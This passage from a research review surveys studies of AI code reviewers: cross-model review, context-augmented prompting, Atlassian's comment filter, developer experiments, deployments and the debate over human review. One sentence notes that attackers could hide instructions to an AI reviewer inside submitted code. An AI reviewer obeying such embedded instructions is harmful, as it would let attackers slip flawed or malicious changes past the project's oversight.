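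The March scoring may also have been faulty. The November paper says that none of its verdicts were "fallback classifications", presumably labels that the software assigns when it can't read the judge's answer. If the March software labelled comments with unreadable verdicts as noise, it would have exaggerated the problem, but neither paper says this happened.

The November result deserves more weight because it covers four models and three judges, and usefulness rose in all 12 combinations, although only 7 of the increases were statistically significant. But usefulness is hard to judge reliably. When three experienced developers sorted 60 comments into bug hits, valid suggestions and noise, each pair agreed on only 48% to 75% of the labels. Self-reflection also tends to lengthen the list of comments, so the number of bad ones can rise even if the share of useful ones stays the same.

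A second pass can instead check each finding and remove the false ones. In the earlier test on radiology reports, this step removed more than half of the flags without losing any correct ones overall. This kind of pass suits a reviewer that raises false alarms, while a second search suits one that misses bugs.

### A different model as the reviewer

Developers sometimes have one company's model review code written by another's, hoping the reviewer will catch defects the first model missed. In an experiment by Xiang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7's reviews repaired far more of GPT-5.5's programs than they broke, but GPT-5.5's reviews broke more of Claude's programs than they repaired.

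| Author | Reviewer | Programs that worked | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none | 71.6% | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none | 91.4% | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | $0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | $0.38 |

Claude working alone did at least as well as any pairing, and it cost about half as much as having Claude review GPT-5.5's code. A developer who can use either model would do best to have Claude write these programs without a review.

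The results suggest that a reviewer's strength matters more than whether it is a different model from the writer. GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts by 12.9 points, so most of the benefit came without a second model. Claude started from a much higher success rate, which left reviewers few faults to repair. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of model order from that of this difference in ability. The two mixed pairings also did not differ significantly on the 116 tasks.

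CRBugBench gives little support to mixing models, either. Merging reviews from Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found slightly fewer bugs than merging three reviews from Sol alone. On SecPRBench, the best three models together found more security flaws than any one of them, but that total counts every finding, with no limit on comments. Different models find some different bugs, and the difficulty is keeping those findings in a list short enough to read.

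In the individual cases that Xiang and colleagues read, successful reviews tended to keep the author's approach and repair one part of it, while harmful ones often replaced working code. In one task, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's correct method for finding the median of a moving window of numbers with one that failed the tests. One of Claude's repairs only removed formatting marks that had prevented the test software from reading the program, so not every "fix" corrected a bug found by review.

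The prompt may have encouraged the rewriting by requiring the reviewer to output a complete program every time. The researchers suggest, but did not test, having the reviewer first decide whether to change anything and keep the author's structure when in doubt. Most review tools avoid part of the problem by writing comments, so the author can reject a bad suggestion.

### Surrounding code, past reviews and project rules

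AI reviewers often miss bugs whose causes lie outside the diff, and they make suggestions that don't fit the project. Supplying more information is the obvious remedy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LAURA*, tested a system that adds three kinds of help to the prompt:

- **Context.** The system supplies the pull request's title and description, the message attached to the change, the file's location and its imports. It also extends the diff to include the whole function around the change, up to three times the diff's original length.
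- **Past reviews.** It searches nearly 300,000 old code changes for the most similar ones, and shows the model what human reviewers wrote about them.
- **Guidance.** It explains the diff format, says what a review should cover, and sets out the order in which to reason about the change.

The test of LAURA used 384 code changes for which people had written a clear, relevant comment. Four experienced developers compared each review with the human comment, without knowing which system had produced the review. With LAURA, 42.2% of GPT-4o's reviews matched the human comment fully or partly, compared with 30.7% for GPT-4o alone. Full matches rose from 15.4% to 20.0%. DeepSeek v3, an open model, improved by similar amounts.

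Removing any one of the three kinds of help lowered the share of full or partial matches by about 3 to 5 points, and removing the past reviews lowered it least. A team with no review history could therefore get much of the benefit from context and guidance alone.

However, the study compared AI reviews with human comments, not with known bugs. The developers classed 57% of the reviews by GPT-4o with LAURA as "uncertain", meaning they made sensible suggestions about something the human reviewer had not raised. Some of these may describe real bugs and others may be nitpicks, so the study shows that LAURA makes AI reviews more like human ones, but not that it helps them find more defects.

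Adding more text to a prompt does not always improve the review. ChatGPT's overlap with human comments fell when Crupi and colleagues gave it many more files. LAURA adds a limited amount of code close to the change, which may be why it helped when adding many files did not, though the two studies also used different models and measures.

Yang, He and colleagues recommend giving reviewers written project instructions and a knowledge base, and naming the qualities the team cares about, such as backward compatibility. This fits their finding that reviewers do worse on private company code, but they did not measure how much such instructions help.

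### Choosing comments by what authors act on

Atlassian's reviewer, Rovo Dev, combines several of these designs in daily use. Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *RovoDev Code Reviewer*, describe how it works:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes comments. Its prompt contains Atlassian's review guidelines, the pull request's title and description, and the related work item from Jira, the company's project-tracking tool.
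2. GPT-4o-mini checks whether each comment fits the code change, and the system discards those that fail.
3. A small language model, ModernBERT, predicts whether each remaining comment will lead the author to change the code. The system posts only those likely to do so.

The paper covers a year of use and more than 54,000 comments in over 1,900 of Atlassian's code repositories. It reports that 38.70% of Rovo Dev's comments led to code changes in later commits, compared with 44.45% of human comments. These figures come from researchers who are all affiliated with Atlassian.

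The gap is much smaller than in Zhong's study of open-source projects, where a related change followed human comments about twice as often as AI comments. Part of the reason is probably the filter, a ModernBERT model that Atlassian trained on more than 50,000 earlier Rovo Dev comments, each labelled by whether the author had changed the code. The filter removes comments that would probably lower Rovo Dev's score, while human reviewers also post questions and remarks that need no change.

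The filter also has a weakness that the success rate doesn't show. According to Atlassian, it reads only the text of the comment, not the code. It can learn which kinds of comments authors usually act on, but it can't check whether a bug report is true. A precise description of a non-existent bug may get the same score as one of a real bug, so the facts have to be checked in the previous step.

Atlassian's own account suggests that the filter strongly affects the success rate. When the company extended Rovo Dev to all its internal repositories, the share of comments that led to changes fell from about 40% to about 33%, then returned to about 40% after Atlassian retrained the filter on data from those repositories. The rate stayed about the same when Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the comment writer. Atlassian takes this as a sign that the filter works with any model, but it also means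 that the rate is a poor measure of how good the underlying reviewer is.

Atlassian counts a comment as a success when the author edits the line it refers to. Alenezi warns that, with rates of this kind, an edit does not prove that the problem is fixed.

Even with the filter, a larger share of Rovo Dev's comments than of human reviewers' comments is about bugs. In another Atlassian comparison, which used GPT-4.1 to sort about 4,000 internal comments, that share was 2.8 times as high for Rovo Dev as for human reviewers. People wrote more about readability and slightly more about design. Rovo Dev's comments on bugs, maintainability and readability (such as names and formatting) led to changes at similar rates, between 36% and 43%.

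Code authors were less likely to act on design comments within the same pull request, because these often require wider changes or more discussion. A filter trained on immediate edits will tend to remove them, even when they describe the most serious problem in the code.

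## Do people review better with an AI reviewer at hand?

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs with and without an AI review. With the AI review, they wrote longer reports but did not find more of the planted problems, finish faster or feel more confident.

### An experiment with 29 developers

The participants had 11.4 years of programming experience on average, and all but one worked as professional developers. They reviewed six programs, including a stopwatch, a to-do list and a tic-tac-toe game, each in a Java or a Python version of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had planted 48 issues across the 12 versions. Most were maintainability issues (78% in Java and 64% in Python), close to the share that Mäntylä and Lassenius found in real reviews. The rest were functional defects, such as a number converter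 using base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

The researchers asked each developer to review three programs, one under each of these conditions:

- **No help.** The developer wrote the review from scratch.
- **ChatGPT's review.** The developer started from a review by ChatGPT Plus, which ran GPT-4. The prompt asked only for "a detailed code review".
- **A complete review.** The developer started from a list of every planted issue. The researchers had written it themselves, but they had ChatGPT reword it and told the developers that an AI had produced it.

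Developers could keep, edit or delete the supplied comments and add their own. Software in their code editor recorded over 50 hours of this work. Not everyone finished all three tasks, so the researchers selected 72 reviews, 24 per condition, with each condition covering the same programs equally often.

| Average per review, unless stated | No help | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
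| Issues in the supplied review | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the developer kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that people found without help averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's other issues averaged 1.6. The finding that AI help adds low-severity issues but no high-severity ones is based on these ratings. In one minor comment, ChatGPT praised a method and said it "might benefit from comments explaining the rationale for each case", although the code was fairly self-explanatory. ChatGPT missed the hexadecimal bug.

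The severity ratings are rough, because the two raters agreed only modestly (weighted kappa 0.315). The difference between 1.8 and 1.6 is also small, so ChatGPT's extra issues were only slightly less severe than the ones people added on their own.

The experiment was too small to rule out a real benefit. Based on the published regression, ChatGPT's review changed the odds of finding a planted issue by a factor between 0.5 and 2, with 95% confidence. For a developer who finds half of the issues alone, that means finding between a third and two-thirds with help. Developers with an AI review took 14 or 15 minutes longer on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors.

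### Why the AI review narrowed the search

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers working alone found half of the planted issues. If developers given ChatGPT's review had also found half of the issues it missed, their final reviews would have contained about 71%, but the median final review contained 50%. Some shortfall is to be expected because the issues ChatGPT missed were probably harder for people too, but developers added very few planted issues to the ones they were given.

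Each review covered about as many lines with AI help as without it, but developers who had received the same AI review mostly commented on the same places. In the Java number converter, for example, three developers working without AI reported eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, while three developers given ChatGPT's review reported only three such issues. A team that asks several people to review a change partly to get different perspectives would lose some of that benefit.

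Checking the supplied comments probably took time and attention away from searching for other defects. Developers given the complete review, which contained no false alarms, still spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote a review from scratch. People may also assume that the AI has already looked everywhere else. A developer in another study said that if any other issue existed, "the bot would have written it". A similar effect occurs without AI. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment with 106 participants in which people were more likely to find a bug if its file came earlier in the review.

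This matters for estimates of what people and AI can find together, such as CRBugBench's 82.1% and Kim and colleagues' simulated journal panels. Both combine AI reviews with reviews that people wrote without seeing the AI's comments. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT saw its comments first and rarely reported bugs it had missed.

Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend showing reviewers the AI review only after they have submitted their own comments. This wouldn't save time, but it would keep the human and AI reviews independent. Crupi and colleagues also see AI comments as a supplement to a finished manual review. Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers catch more bugs this way.

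### Would a newer model change the result?

No one appears to have published a direct repeat of the experiment with a newer model. Crupi and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original, plan controlled experiments on how human and AI reviewers can cooperate.

The complete review simulated an AI reviewer that finds every defect. Developers kept almost all of its comments, so their final reviews were much better. This suggests that if a newer model finds more real bugs, people will probably accept most of them and their reviews should improve. But even perfect comments saved no time, since people still had to read the code to check them.

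The simulation was also unrealistically favorable because it supplied only correct comments, while real AI reviewers make some false ones. Developers accepted 89% of ChatGPT's comments, so people could accept false ones too. The experiment did not measure how often that happened.

### The Beko deployment

Beko, a multinational home appliance maker, began using an AI reviewer in November 2023, a version of the open-source PR-Agent running on GPT-4. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) covers three projects with 4,335 pull requests, 1,568 of them from after the tool's introduction. Some of the researchers worked at Beko but left the results and discussion to the others.

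Beko required authors to label each comment before merging. They chose "resolved" if they had implemented the suggestion, "won't fix" if it was faulty or impossible to implement, and "closed" if they had left it for some other reason. Authors labelled 73.8% of 1,408 AI comments as resolved and 21.3% as "won't fix". The resolved share ranged from 55% to 90% across projects.

Alenezi includes this 73.8% among the rates that do not prove a defect is gone. The "resolved" label implies that authors implemented about 1,040 suggestions, but Cihan and colleagues counted only 88 commits between the AI's comments and the first human comment, and 69 after human reviewers had commented. One commit can deal with several comments, and the counts of suggestions and commits may not cover the same pull requests. Still, the researchers acknowledge that some authors may have chosen "resolved" for comments they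 had not implemented.

Pull requests took longer to close after the tool arrived, but not in every project:

| Project | Average time to close, before | After | Human comments per pull request, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| All | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min | 0.31 | 0.28 |

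The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the company, such as summer holidays, could have caused part of the increase. Pull request authors may also have spent the extra time fixing real problems. Project 2 is the hardest to interpret. Its pull requests closed in half the time, and human reviewers made almost 80% fewer comments. Either the AI had dealt with the problems people used to point out, or people had stopped looking for them. The study didn't count bugs, so it can't show which happened.

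Of 22 developers surveyed, 14 saw a minor improvement in code quality. Ten thought the tool had sped up development and three thought it had slowed it down, although closing times had risen overall.

Other companies' results on review time are mixed. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025), a report on developer productivity, cites an earlier experiment with over 200 engineers in which an AI review assistant cut average review time by 23%. In a randomised trial described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), showing reviewers AI-suggested code changes made reviews take 5.5% longer, because reviewers felt they had to check the suggestions. The slowdown disappeared when the company showed the suggestions to code authors and collapsed them for reviewers. Whether AI help saves time therefore depends partly on who has to read it.

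### Faster decisions on a million pull requests

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how AI reviewers change the review process. It covers 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects, from May 2022 to February 2026. The team, which also compared AI and human comments on GitHub, divided each project's history into three periods: before any generative AI reviewer, after the first language-model reviewer, and after the first AI agent that could explore the project or run tools.

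They found three patterns of adoption. The table compares the period before AI with the period of AI agents, and gives review time in days per 1,000 changed lines.

| Pattern | Share of projects | Pull requests with an AI agent | Review time, before | With agents | Pull requests with a "review smell", before | With agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual adoption | 46% | 36% | 8.5 | 6.0 | 83.8% | 85.8% |
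| Early, heavy use of language models | 22% | 93% | 5.4 | 5.3 | 83.6% | 88.0% |
| Rapid adoption of agents | 32% | 76% | 10.4 | 5.9 | 81.0% | 83.5% |

The reductions in review time for the first and last patterns were statistically significant, as was the rise in review smells for the projects that adopted language models early. A review smell is a warning sign in the process, such as a change of more than 500 lines, a decision that takes over two days, or a description that lacks context. More than 80% of pull requests had at least one smell before AI arrived, so a smell is weak evidence about any single review. The paper concludes that reviews got faster but not better, although it did not measure whether reviewers found more bugs.

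Most of the increase came from a smell called Review Buddies, which applies when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A project that runs one AI reviewer on every change will almost always trigger it, even if its human reviewers are as varied as before, so the increase is weak evidence that reviews got worse.

The gain in speed may also be overstated. Review time is measured in days per 1,000 lines, so a 100-line change approved in one day counts as 10, and a 500-line change approved in one day counts as 2. If AI tools lead authors to submit larger changes, this figure will fall even if reviewers decide no faster. But in the two patterns where reviews got faster, decisions that took more than two days were also less common when an agent started the review, so some of the gain is probably real.

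How people took part is more worrying than the smells. When an agent started the review or several agents took part, 75% to 95% of reviews consisted of an agent's summary of the change and one short comment from a person. In one example, the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the change. Someone could write such a reply after reading the change carefully or after reading only the summary.

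### What reviewers say about working with AI

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* reports how reviewers see these changes, based on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses. The paper doesn't name the company it studied, but three of its four authors work at Microsoft. About 9% of the developers invited to the survey responded, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

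Of those asked, 78% said that AI had raised the quality of their reviews and 4% that it had lowered it, while 68% said that it had made them faster and 11% that it had made them slower. Yet developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests than those who did not, probably because people with the longest queues have the most reason to use AI. Opinions about speed are also unreliable, as the Beko survey shows.

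In 54% of answers, respondents said AI comments had missed some important issues at least half the time. In 46%, they said relying on AI had left them worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. Respondents had found useful ways to deal with other difficulties, such as wordy or imprecise comments, but the researchers found no helpful strategy for overreliance.

AI also adds to the reviewers' workload by helping authors write more code. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 60% of the reviewers saw overly large changes more often, and 13% saw them less often. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted to became more common for 47% and less common for 19%.

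Respondents most often rated self-review among the most helpful strategies, with authors reviewing their own pull requests, by hand or with AI, before asking a colleague. This could preserve some of the colleague's independence if the AI's comments are gone by the time the colleague looks. It also leaves the author to check those comments, and the author knows the change best if they understand the code. Nearly half of respondents said that authors now fail more often to explain their changes.

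### Should people still review every change?

Organisations disagree on whether people should review code. According to *Level Up!*, the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Guidelines from Debian, a Linux distribution, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require a person to review every pull request.

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that mandatory human review is now unnecessary because coding agents can find defects, enforce conventions and explain changes more cheaply. Monperrus also calls having AI write code and people check it a dead end, because AI-written code can look right while containing subtle errors, and because the number of reviewers doesn't grow with the amount of code. The paper presents no new data.

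The evidence partly supports the second argument. Some reviewers give short approvals after an AI summary or admit to being less thorough, which suggests that some human review is now a formality. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a firm that began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval after management ordered staff to double their output. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed stable. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but developers revert only changes whose problems they notice and consider serious enough to undo.

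The claim that agents can replace people in finding defects is weaker, because AI review could be unreliable even if human review gives false assurance. In CRBugBench, the best AI reviewer missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had caught. Monperrus suggests requiring several agents to agree before approving a change, but the models in SecPRBench often missed the same flaws, which this requirement would not catch. Monperrus also acknowledges that an attacker could hide instructions to the AI reviewer in the submitted code, a problem with no complete solution.

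Others want people to concentrate on design, context and maintainability and leave routine defects to AI. This is already happening to some extent, as 71% of respondents to *Level Up!* said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns. The benchmarks support this division of labour, since people had their clearest advantage on maintainability. People also use reviews to ask questions and share knowledge, which Zhong and colleagues found AI reviewers rarely do.

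Monperrus replies that architecture belongs in design documents and separate design reviews, because reviewers of individual changes mostly comment on surface issues. But more than half of the maintainability issues in Mäntylä's company reviews concerned the structure of the code. Respondents to *Level Up!* were also more likely to agree than disagree that authors now discuss designs with them less before submitting code, so the review may be their first chance to object to a design.

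The problem with this division is that people may not be able to judge a design without reading the code. One interviewee called code review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". A reviewer who no longer reads individual lines also won't catch the bugs that AI misses.

A third option is to match human effort to the risk and complexity of the change. Monperrus comes close to this position by keeping human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which someone must be legally accountable, so the disagreement is mostly about how many changes need a human reviewer.

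Many projects seem to vary human review informally by type of change. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some pull requests without review. For changes written by AI agents, the no-review rate was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring and 25% for bug fixes. For human-written changes, it was between 8% and 14% for every type. Giving bug fixes the most attention makes sense, since AI reviewers in CRBugBench did worse on them. For the same reason, a team could have a person review large changes.

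Skipping human review of refactoring and tests is riskier than it looks. Refactoring is about maintainability, which is best left to human reviewers. Tests are part of the automatic checks that are supposed to replace human review of later changes, and some interviewees in *Level Up!* complained that AI-written tests can be empty or fitted too closely to the code. The author's record has also become a less reliable guide to risk. Reviewers used to look less closely at code from colleagues with a good record, but one interviewee now reviews every pull request as closely as an intern's, because it is no longer clear how much of the code the author wrote or understood.
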